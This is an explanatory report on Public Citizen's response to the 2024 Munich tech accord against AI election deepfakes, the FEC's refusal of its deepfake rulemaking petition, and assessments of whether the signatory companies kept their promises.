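# Public Citizen's response to the 2024 Munich AI elections accord

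## What did the accord promise, and what did Public Citizen say about it?

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (the accord) is a voluntary agreement between technology companies. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. They promised to work against AI-made fakes that could deceive voters in that year's elections. Seven more companies signed later, and the conference's page for the accord lists all 27. Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, welcomed the accord the day it was announced, but said it was "not enough" and called for binding rules.

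Public Citizen is a nonprofit consumer group that the activist Ralph Nader founded in 1971, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen*. It lobbies Congress, sues the government and petitions regulators. Public Citizen says on its *About Us* page that it has a million members and supporters and takes no government or corporate money. Before the Munich meeting, it had petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, for a rule on political deepfakes.

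A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. By early 2024, a good one cost very little to make. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wrote in the company's *Meeting the moment* (2024) that his researchers had spent less than $20 on computing time to produce videos of him, with matching voice and lips, giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, two languages he can speak only a few words of.

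Such fakes had already reached campaigns. The Washington Post (2024) reported that an advertisement supporting Ron DeSantis, then a Republican presidential candidate, imitated Donald Trump's voice. Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described two more cases. In Slovakia, an apparently AI-made recording had a leading candidate claiming to rig the September 2023 vote. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to stay home. Bond added that researchers traced the cloned voice to the tools of ElevenLabs, which later signed the accord.

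More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. In the United States, Congress had passed no law on AI in politics. The Federal Communications Commission had just confirmed that AI voices in robocalls were illegal, but O'Brien and Swenson noted in their Associated Press article, *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*, that the ruling did not cover social media or campaign advertisements. State legislators were moving faster, and by Public Citizen's count, which Bond cited, they had introduced bills on election deepfakes in some 32 states since the start of the year.

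### What the companies signed

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers "Deceptive AI Election Content". It defines this as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake a candidate, an election official or another key figure in an election, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The definition does not include written text, so it does not cover a chatbot that types out the wrong polling date. It also excludes "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing, although the signatories acknowledged that these can do similar harm.

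The accord is also limited to publicly accessible, large-scale platforms and open foundational models (general-purpose AI models that anyone can obtain and build on). It excludes models and demonstrations meant for research or "for primarily business-to-business" use, on the grounds that they present different risks. This is partly reasonable, since a bank's internal document tool is unlikely to be used to make deepfakes of candidates. But the accord contains no test for "primarily" and appoints nobody to apply one, so each company could decide for itself which of its products are exempt.

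Within that scope the signatories made eight commitments:

| | The commitment in plain words | Wording that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop and use technology that identifies AI-made content or certifies where content came from | "Working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate" |
| 2 | Assess their models for the risk of election deepfakes | Only "models in scope"; no duty to publish the results |
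| 3 | Look for deceptive election content on their platforms | "Seeking to detect"; a list of methods this "might include" |
| 4 | Deal with what they find | "Seeking to appropriately address"; a list of responses this "may include" |
| 5 | Share methods and warnings across the industry | "Exploring pathways to share" tools and signals |
| 6 | Tell the public how they handle such content | Examples only, with no set form or date |
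| 7 | Talk to civil society groups and academics | "Continuing to engage", through "established channels" |
| 8 | Help the public to recognise deception | "Supporting efforts", with a choice of methods |

The first commitment relies on provenance signals, which are watermarks or metadata that record where a piece of content came from. Under C2PA, an industry standard for such records, an image generator can attach signed metadata stating which product made the picture and when. But anyone can strip the metadata out. Smith conceded this and proposed backing up the metadata with an invisible watermark, or with a digital fingerprint that lets people match an image to a record in a secure database. In a 2024 analysis for the Brennan Center, a think tank at New York University's law school, Larry Norden and David Evan Harris wrote that removing the C2PA mark takes seconds. They had more hope for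 SynthID, a Google watermark designed to survive removal attempts, if Google would share it with the other signatories.

Commitment 4 is worded so softly that only a signatory that did nothing would clearly breach it. If a platform finds a deepfake of a candidate, it must "seek to" address the video appropriately, with attention to free expression and in particular to satire, art and political speech. A company that considered the video and left it up without a label could answer that it did seek to address it, and judged a label inappropriate. The text never mentions removal, even as an example. O'Brien and Swenson reported that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes, though Norden and Harris, otherwise severe critics, read a promise of removal "when needed" into the accord.

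Some of the accord's firmest-sounding language is in its seven opening goals, not its eight commitments. The much-quoted phrase "swift and proportionate responses" comes from the goals, as does the phrase "reasonable precautions" against the making of deepfakes. A company may be "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" these precautions, so research alone would be enough. Another goal is a collective effort to evaluate how the companies' handling of such content turned out, but none of the commitments directly covers this.

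The accord has no metrics, reporting deadlines, outside audits or penalties. The Munich Security Conference (2024) said in its launch notice that the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to each company's services. That was unavoidable with signatories as different as TikTok and the chip designer Arm, but it also left companies to judge which commitments applied to them. The commitments ran only "through 2024", so they lapsed about two months after the US presidential election. In June 2026, 24 civil society organisations were still asking companies to commit or recommit to the same measures for future elections, in a statement published as Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). Public Citizen did not sign it.

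The accord is therefore a voluntary commitment in the usual sense, a public promise that no law or contract enforces. However, US regulators can sometimes act against companies that break public promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary, argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce AI pledges that leading companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The same argument might apply to the accord, but a regulator would first have to show that a company had broken its promise, and the accord's phrase "seeking to" makes that hard.

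The promises were not very new either. According to Norden and Harris, half the signatories had already made the same or similar promises at the White House, and Bond found that the accord mostly described work already under way, such as labelling AI-made images.

### Gilbert's statement

Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's executive vice president, gave the group's response in two short paragraphs. The headline, which begins "Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI" and ends "Laws and Regulations Still Needed", is friendlier than later summaries might suggest.

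Gilbert wrote that without guardrails, the 2024 election would "almost certainly be rife with deception and interference" that generative AI had made worse. She was "happy to see" the companies take voluntary steps against what were likely to be some of the worst abuses. "Committing to self-police will help," she wrote of the accord, "but it's not enough."

Then came the demands. She wanted AI companies to hold back technology that posed major election risks, "especially text-to-video", until there were "substantial and adequate safeguards". Text-to-video tools turn a written description into a film clip, and the timing was pointed. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had unveiled such a tool just the day before, and Bond reported that it could make realistic videos up to a minute long. (OpenAI did in the end keep the tool, Sora, from the public until after the US elections, according to CyberScoop.)

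Gilbert also asked every signatory to "affirmatively support" pending federal and state laws on political deepfakes and the regulations needed to control them. In effect, she was asking the companies to lobby for limits on their own products. In the accord, the signatories acknowledged only that protecting elections "will require government leadership", and none promised to back a bill.

Gilbert's last request was that companies "not introduce dangerous new technologies until those legal protections are in place". This is much stricter than holding a product back until it is safe, because a company can build safeguards itself but has to wait for legislators to pass a law. Bond noted that the federal proposals had not gained much traction. Taken literally, the request could have kept a video generator off the market for years. Gilbert's terms were also loose, since she did not say which technologies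 counted as dangerous or who would decide when safeguards were adequate.

She objected to self-policing itself, so she would presumably have objected to a more tightly worded accord too. Most of the outside criticism concerned the accord's noncommittal verbs, its exclusion of business products and the missing reports, but she mentioned none of these.

Public Citizen had responded similarly before. When the White House hosted the heads of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for an earlier meeting on AI, the group's president, Robert Weissman, described a useful step forward, with much more needed, in *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*. On the day of the accord, Weissman directed his harsh criticism at the FEC. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he said the agency was "asleep at the wheel" and should ban political deepfakes "without delay".

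### Harsher responses

Other advocacy groups gave the companies far less credit. Free Press, which campaigns on media and technology policy, issued a press release, *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), whose subtitle begins "More Empty Promises". Its senior counsel, Nora Benavidez, said that technology companies pledge to meet vague democratic standards in every election cycle and then fail to deliver fully.

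As evidence for this, Free Press had documented that Meta, Twitter (now X) and YouTube dropped 17 policies between November 2022 and November 2023, including rules against false claims about the 2020 election. Over the same period, the companies laid off more than 40,000 people, with significant cuts to content moderation staff. Benavidez therefore wanted the companies to rehire, to have human reviewers oversee all moderation decisions and political ad purchases, and to staff teams that know the local languages. Eight days later, her colleague Timothy Karr called the accord a "toothless pledge" in a fundraising email, *Big Tech's toothless agreement* (Karr, 2024). Gilbert's statement contains nothing like the word "toothless", which came from Free Press.

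Accountable Tech (2024), another campaign group, did not welcome the accord. Nicole Gill, its executive director, said the companies had rushed to release AI with little regard for its power to spread disinformation and hate. "We needed labels on AI content yesterday", she said. She added that without a strong provenance standard already in place, voters would struggle to tell truth from fiction that year.

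The three groups wanted different things. Free Press doubted that these companies would do the work and asked for staff to do it. Gill objected simply that the labels were late. Public Citizen accepted that the accord would do some good, but asked for a law and a halt to risky releases until the law was in place. Common Dreams quoted Gilbert and Benavidez together and described their reaction as "deep skepticism", which fits Benavidez better.

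### The case for a voluntary accord

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose wording as deliberate. He told the Associated Press that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not an attempt "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". He also argued, Bond reported, that AI-made content moves between platforms so quickly that one company's defences are only as good as the industry's. On that view, a broad pact with weak terms could be more effective than a strict one that few would sign. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group. X, which had cut its moderation teams sharply under Elon Musk, signed, though it was absent from the draft The Washington Post had seen three days earlier. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign.

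Christoph Heusgen, the conference's chairman, called the accord "a crucial step in advancing election integrity". Smith described it more modestly, as one of many steps. He treated its terms as a minimum and said Microsoft would remove deepfakes covered by the accord from LinkedIn and its gaming network, open a page where candidates could report fakes of themselves, and publish an annual transparency report. He also wrote that new laws would be needed, because the technology sector could not protect elections alone and it would not be proper if it could, since "no one elected any tech executive". His position is close to Gilbert's, except that she also demanded that companies hold back products until the laws are in place.

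The most direct answer to the critics came from Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank. Its *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) described complaints that the accord was vague and unenforceable as valid "but also beside the point". It argued that nobody yet had a complete solution to write into law, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for the 2024 elections. Companies, it said, could act at once, and many already had the staff and tools.

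This is a strong argument against waiting for mandatory global rules, but a weaker excuse for the missing reports. Norden and Harris asked each signatory to report monthly on its new policies, the staff and money it had put into identifying AI-made material, and how much of that material it had taken down. The companies could have written this into the accord before they went to Munich, without any legislation.

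## What rule did Public Citizen ask the FEC for, and why did it not get one?

Public Citizen asked the FEC for a rule confirming that an existing law forbids candidates from deceiving voters with deepfakes of their opponents. The rule would have had the force of law without a vote in Congress. The FEC refused in September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, and issued non-binding guidance instead. Its Republican chairman thought the agency had no power to issue the rule, and two of its three Democrats settled for the guidance.

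### The law against fraudulent misrepresentation

The law in question is 52 U.S.C. 30124, part of the Federal Election Campaign Act. Its two prohibitions cover different people.

Part (a) applies to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently misrepresent themselves, or an organisation they control, as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), "damaging" refers only to messages intended to suppress votes for the victim. Part (b) bars anyone from soliciting money by posing as acting for a candidate or party.

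Sean Cooksey, the FEC's chairman in 2024, gave an example of each in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. In 2000, the campaign of a Republican House candidate in California sent a letter criticising her Democratic opponent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken part (a). Under part (b), a court ruled against the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 by pretending that it represented the Republican Party.

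### Two petitions

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC twice in 2023, and the first petition quickly failed. The FEC has six members, normally three from each party, and needs four votes to act. Commissioner Ellen Weintraub's motion on 22 June was only to publish the petition for public comment, but it failed 3–3, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, according to the FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2023). Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) reports that a technical omission in the petition and doubts about the agency's authority contributed to the failure.

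The group filed again on 13 July, this time asking the FEC to amend 11 CFR 110.16(a), the regulation that repeats part (a) of the statute almost word for word. The amendment would apply the law's penalties to any candidate or campaign agent who used "deliberately false AI-generated content" to fraudulently misrepresent a rival or another party. A campaign could still run a deepfake if the advertisement carried a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that AI had generated the content and that it did not show real events.

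The proposal was therefore closer to a labelling requirement than to a ban, although Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, told reporters that the FEC "must use its authority to ban deepfakes". Fifty members of Congress wrote in support of taking comments, and on 10 August the commissioners voted 6–0 to do so, as Roll Call reported in *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward* (2023). The FEC received more than 2,000 comments.

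### Does a deepfaker speak "for" the victim?

Much of the legal dispute was about the word "for". Part (a) forbids candidates to misrepresent *themselves* as speaking for someone else. It is not obvious that this covers candidates who misrepresent *their opponents*, which was the subject of the amendment.

Public Citizen's *Comment to FEC*, filed in October 2023, tried to close this gap by arguing that a candidate who fabricates an opponent's words is speaking "for" that opponent and hiding who the real speaker is. It then applied four tests that Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, had set out in 2018: whether the message misrepresents who is speaking, whether it lacks an adequate disclosure, whether it would fool a reasonable person, and whether its maker intended to deceive.

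The disclosure test was the difficult one for Public Citizen, because campaigns usually state who is behind an advertisement, and Goodman treated a proper notice of that kind as strong evidence against fraud. Public Citizen answered with an example in which Candidate Jones posts a fake video of Candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth. Voters can see that Jones posted it but still believe that Smith said it. Only a label stating that the video is a deepfake would correct the mistake.

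The Republican National Committee read the law more narrowly, as a ban on impersonation, not on deception in general. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-made pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the committee argued that this was lawful as long as the campaign did not claim to be acting for Trump. Cooksey agreed, and had precedents for this reading. In 1993, for instance, the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate but named its real sender. He thought a deepfake of an opponent was more like defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

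Those precedents are strong when an advertisement names its sponsor but much weaker when a campaign releases a fake anonymously. In its 2002 explanation of part (a), quoted in a footnote in Cooksey's own statement, the FEC said a candidate would violate it by, for example, distributing damaging letters and fraudulently attributing them to an opponent. It is hard to see how an unsigned fake recording of the opponent would differ. The FEC could probably have written a narrow rule for such cases even on a cautious view of its powers.

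### The decision of September 2024

The petition was still pending when the companies signed the accord in February 2024, and Weissman was already complaining about the delay. On 8 August, Cooksey told Axios (2024) that the FEC would not propose new rules on AI in political advertising that year. Axios wrote that the election would probably still depend on voluntary action by technology companies.

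Weissman replied the same day in Public Citizen's *FEC Should Reverse Dangerous Decision To Not Regulate Deepfakes*, saying that a refusal by the FEC to regulate would be "a shameful abrogation of its responsibilities". He called it "preposterous" for the agency to wait for fraud and study the consequences before trying to prevent it. He cited a deepfake that Elon Musk had recently posted as a reminder that platforms could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

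The commissioners postponed their vote twice, from mid-August to the end of the month and then to September. In the meantime, a group of lawmakers wrote to the FEC in support of the petition, Spectrum News (2024) reported. The commissioners voted on 19 September. They voted 3–1 against a rulemaking, with two abstentions, and then 5–1 for each of two documents, according to Torchinsky and Roberts (2024) in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. One document closed the petition, and the other was an interpretive rule, which is guidance on how an agency reads existing law.

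The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), is about a page long and calls the statute "technology neutral". The statute covers fraudulently claiming to act for another candidate or party, whether the person uses AI, a forged signature or a doctored document. The guidance "does not bind the Commission" or the public, and it creates no new duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* notes that the decision did not require any new labels on political advertisements.

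The rule clearly covers some uses of AI. A swindler who clones a senator's voice to ask for donations breaks part (b), just as he would by forging a letter. But the rule does not settle whether a candidate breaks part (a) by publishing a deepfake of an opponent, which is what Public Citizen had asked. The FEC chose to decide that case by case.

Weissman had made this criticism when the draft came out, saying in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that it resolved "a question that was never in doubt". He was right, since even Cooksey accepted that the law already covered AI content that amounted to fraudulent misrepresentation. The interpretive rule did not clarify much about whether the law also covered deepfakes of opponents. Cooksey, who signed the rule as chairman, wrote on the day of the vote that such deepfakes "go well beyond the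 statute's terms", while Weissman thought the same text left the matter open and promised to bring complaints when suitable examples appeared.

### Cooksey's other reasons

Cooksey mainly argued that the FEC lacked the authority to make the rule. He pointed to bills in Congress that would give the agency power over deceptive AI content, which it would not need if it already had that power. But one of those bills, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would bind "any person" and not only candidates, so Congress could have good reason to pass it even if part (a) already covered deepfakes by candidates.

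He also argued that the FEC had no technical expertise and very little relevant experience. It had not yet considered any enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving AI. This was a fair reason to be cautious about writing a detailed code, but the petition asked for only one clarification.

His constitutional argument was that a rule against deceptive AI advertisements would restrict political speech based on its content, so courts would probably strike it down if a milder measure, such as disclosure, were available. Public Citizen's proposal answers much of this objection because it would have let campaigns use deepfakes they labelled. The group also argued that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that the usual remedy of answering false speech with true speech works badly against deepfakes. The victim of a convincing deepfake can only deny what voters think they have seen.

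Cooksey's last argument against a rulemaking was that technology companies had "already taken voluntary and proactive steps" against harmful uses of AI. He cited their July 2023 White House pledges, not the accord, but the same reasoning would apply to the accord. Gilbert had welcomed self-policing in February as helpful but no substitute for a law, and by September the head of the FEC was using it as a reason not to make a rule.

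### The Democrats divide

Two Democratic commissioners, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, joined Republicans in declining to support the petition and worked out the interpretive rule with two of the Republicans. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), they said the rule gave "sought-after clarity" before the election. They called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and looked to Congress and the states for broader measures.

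They also doubted that formal rules would stop foreign governments and other rogue actors, who were far less likely than a candidate's campaign to obey a labelling requirement. That is true, but it is a poor argument against this petition, because the rule it requested would have applied to campaigns.

Weintraub, the third Democrat, supported the petition. She accepted that the statute had limits, but argued that if the FEC had acted faster, it could have issued a rule before November that settled how to recognise fraudulent misrepresentation and what difference a disclaimer makes.

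Public Citizen's leaders criticized the compromise. Gilbert, by then co-president with Weissman, called the decision "spineless and shameful", according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*. She was also angry that the agency had taken more than a year to reach it. Weissman said the agency had adopted not a compromise position but "a compromised position".

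### Whom the rule would have bound

Even if the FEC had granted the whole request, the rule would not have covered most of what the accord addresses. Part (a) applies to candidates, their agents and the organisations they control, and an FEC regulation cannot extend a statute to anyone else. The rule could have applied to a deceptive picture of Trump made by DeSantis's campaign, but not to the same picture made by an independent political committee. Public Citizen conceded in its comment that the rule would have "limited reach" and would not address abuses by outside groups, but thought it worthwhile because many of the deepfakes in the 2024 race had by then come from candidates and their agents.

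The petition would have placed no new duties on AI developers or platforms. It would not have required the company whose tool generated the picture to watermark it, or the social network that carried it to find or label it. The signatories had taken on those jobs in Munich. The petition could not have made any of the accord's promises binding, and the accord put no obligations on candidates, so the two addressed different parts of the problem.

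### Other federal routes

Public Citizen was also pursuing wider measures. In his August statement, Weissman urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, to go ahead with a disclosure standard it had proposed that summer. The standard would have required television and radio stations to announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. It would have covered advertisements from outside groups as well as candidates, but not social media posts. The FEC and the FCC quarrelled over the plan, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted it.

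Weissman also wanted Congress to act, and it had several bills to consider. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video of candidates to influence an election. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have had the FEC write disclaimer rules for AI content. In the summer of 2024, a Senate committee approved a series of bipartisan bills on AI in elections. In the week of the FEC's vote, Representatives Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced another such bill. Schiff called it "really probably the lowest hanging fruit there is", though its sponsors admitted that it was unlikely to pass.

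None of this produced a federal standard. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that Congress still had not set one by October 2026.

### An agency without a quorum

The FEC had promised to judge deepfakes case by case, but in spring 2025 it lost the ability to decide cases. President Trump fired Weintraub, and resignations left the agency short of the four members it needs to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions. By late 2025 only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained.

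On 7 December 2026, the Senate was preparing to vote on two Republican nominees who would restore the FEC's quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the agency had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest gap in its history, and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. About a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The FEC is not known to have applied its interpretive rule to any deepfake, before or after it lost its quorum.

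Candidates meanwhile produced the kind of deepfakes Weissman had been expecting. In November 2025, Republican congressman Mike Collins was running for the Senate in Georgia, and his campaign made a deepfake video of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. AJC's *Politically Georgia* (2025) asked the leading candidates to promise not to mislead voters with such videos, and only Ossoff gave a clear yes.

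In August 2026, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted an AI-made video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appeared to say that she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible", which she had never said. Public Citizen reads part (a) as making such a deceptive video illegal unless it carries a clear label. Under Cooksey's reading, the video is probably legal because Van Orden posted it under his own name. With no working FEC to decide between the two readings, Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter, and he responded with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

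## Did the companies do what they had promised?

Many of the signatories reported doing at least some of what they had promised in Munich, while a few gave no account. This reporting is well documented, but nobody outside the companies checked it, and there is little evidence that the accord protected voters or changed what happened in the 2024 elections.

### Warner's inquiry

Three months after the accord, Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it was time for the companies to "show us the beef". Researchers quoted in CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) had similar complaints. Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what the companies were doing and how well it worked. Outsiders had trouble finding out. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited researchers from deliberately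 bypassing its safeguards without its support, so an independent team could not freely test whether the safeguards would stop an election deepfake.

In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done. On 7 August his office published 20 replies in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024) and named four companies that had not replied: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Warner gave the others credit for clear policies and for testing their models before release. But he saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in enforcement, and few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it.

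Warner was also "deeply concerned" that the companies had no robust, standard way to share information about deepfakes. This gap was serious because Nick Clegg of Meta had justified the accord as a common defence for the industry.

Dave Leichtman, who worked on civic responsibility at Microsoft, was confident that the companies would keep their promises. He told CyberScoop that people could look back after the election at how the companies had done, and that he hoped the Brennan Center would agree they had done a good job.

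### The Brennan Center's review

The Brennan Center was not very impressed with what the companies had done. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the accord, assessed all 27 signatories on the eight commitments. The assessment drew on three opportunities the companies had been given to report progress: Warner's letter, a round of updates for the accord's website in September 2024, and a request the Brennan Center sent in December.

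The reviewers rated every commitment as met, partly met or not met for each of the three opportunities, and a company's final score on a commitment was the best of its three ratings. They marked a commitment "not applicable" if it was irrelevant to the company's business. Arm, for example, designs processors, so it did not need a policy on deepfakes.

About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information. (This figure seems to include LinkedIn and GitHub, because their owner, Microsoft, mentioned them in its reply.) About half posted an update on the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. Even in the replies to Warner, which had no length limit, the average was only 75 percent.

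The scores of individual companies varied enormously. These are the totals for eight of them, counted from the scoresheet in Brennan Center (2025):

| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Opportunities used, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TikTok | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stability AI | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
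| X | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Companies did particularly badly on the commitment to tell the public how they handle deceptive content. Of the 23 companies it applied to, only six fully met it.

Google's reply to Warner was the kind of answer the reviewers wanted. It covered the SynthID watermark, YouTube's requirement that creators disclose realistic AI-made content, and limits on which election questions the Gemini chatbot would answer. Google also reported spending €25 million on media literacy.

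X's reply was much vaguer about AI. Wifredo Fernández (2024), the company's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". In June, five months before the US election, X was still "exploring" ways to detect AI-generated content and working on a feature that would let users label their own.

Fernández was far more specific about Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note only when people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. A note about an image also appears on other posts with the same image, and Fernández reported that about 3,500 such notes were showing on more than 331,000 posts. This is a useful defence against deepfakes, because users need to debunk a picture only once. But X had Community Notes before it signed the accord, so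 the strongest part of its reply described something it would probably have done anyway.

### Silence, and good marks

A "not met" rating in the review means that a company provided no information about a commitment, not that the reviewers caught it breaking its promise. According to the methodology in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of these ratings went to companies that had submitted no report, and the other 34.5 percent went to companies whose reports did not address the commitment.

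Ratings based on companies' replies can be misleading, as OpenAI's case shows. In May 2024 Anna Makanju (2024), a vice president at the company, answered Warner's letter. The reviewers found that her reply did not mention assessing existing models for risk, and rated that commitment "not met". Yet the same month, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had a network of outside red-teamers, who try to misuse a product to find its weaknesses. OpenAI described this network to the Brennan Center some months later, and the company's rating rose to "met". NetApp's row of zeros may not mean much either, since the company sells data storage and probably had little to do under the accord.

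Good ratings are not reliable evidence of action either. The reviewers assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside information, so the ratings partly reflect how well each company described its work. For example, Google scored "met" on public education for its reply to Warner but only "partly met" for its website update, which mentioned Google's support for media literacy in a single general sentence.

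Amazon's top score for assessing the risk of election deepfakes is particularly hard to justify. It rests on an email from Ellen Schrantz (2025), who described testing Amazon's models for several risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, but did not mention elections. The reviewers may have found something more relevant on pages that Amazon linked to. The best-of-three rule also favoured companies that replied often, since each reply was another chance to score.

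So the review is good evidence of how poorly the companies reported, but weak evidence of what they did. The Brennan Center acknowledged that outsiders often could not verify even the detailed reports, and blamed the accord's lack of metrics and outside audits. It recommended that companies pay into a common fund for independent audits of any future accord.

### What the companies say they did

The signatories did take some action after the accord, and some of their claims are easy to check because anyone can read a published policy or see a label. AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* lists several changes. GitHub, which hosts software projects, changed its rules in April 2024 to cover tools built for making synthetic disinformation, and cited its commitments under the accord. In May, Meta began labeling images from other companies' generators when it detected provenance signals in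 them. Microsoft opened its promised reporting page for candidates, and by September it had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries.

Other entries look padded. Meta listed its requirement that political advertisers disclose their use of AI, but that requirement had started in January 2024, a month before the accord. LG AI Research listed ChatEXAONE, an assistant meant to make LG's own employees more productive, because it cites its sources. In an update on its progress in transparency, Meta also mentioned that it was making its "AI info" label less visible on pictures that had been edited rather than generated with AI. The label would move from the post itself to the post's menu, about two months before the US election.

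None of this shows much about results. Useful measures would be how many election deepfakes each platform found, how many it missed, and how long they stayed up. TikTok came closest to providing such figures, telling the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them. But those policies cover much more than election deepfakes, and the percentage leaves out every video that TikTok never removed.

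### Musk's post on X

In late July 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Its creator had labelled it a parody, but Musk did not say so in his post. Robert Weissman cited this deepfake in his August statement.

Seven weeks earlier, Fernández had told Warner that X prohibited synthetic media likely to deceive people and cause "widespread confusion on public issues". X nevertheless left the post up, and Musk defended it as parody. His argument had some merit, since the script was crude enough that many viewers must have recognised the joke, and the accord told companies to pay attention to satire. But the accord lets each platform judge its own content, so the people at X who would have had to rule against the video worked for Musk, who had posted it.

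The episode did not affect X's score. X's only "met" in the review was for dealing appropriately with deceptive election content, and the reviewers based that rating on the written policies in Fernández's letter without considering whether X applied them.

### Did the accord affect the elections?

The wave of deepfakes that many people feared in 2024 did not arrive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

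Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a fake similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. The accord did not cover cheapfakes, so even full compliance would not have affected most of those fakes.

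These counts are surely too low, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and recorded. A list kept by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Still, other assessments also point to limited damage. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the UK, France, the rest of Europe or the US, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Warner himself wrote in March 2026 that the best-known attempts to manipulate the US elections had "largely failed", as quoted in his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

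Romania is a possible exception. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) notes that the country's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled the presidential election over Russian interference. It also notes that US intelligence agencies found Russia and Iran using generative AI in attempts to interfere in the US election, though this doesn't show that they changed any votes.

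There were few harmful deepfakes in 2024, but it is impossible to know whether the accord was the reason. There would probably also have been few if the danger had been exaggerated from the start. Two of the most alarming cases, the fake recording in Slovakia and the Biden robocall, happened before the companies signed, so they aren't evidence of how well the accord worked.

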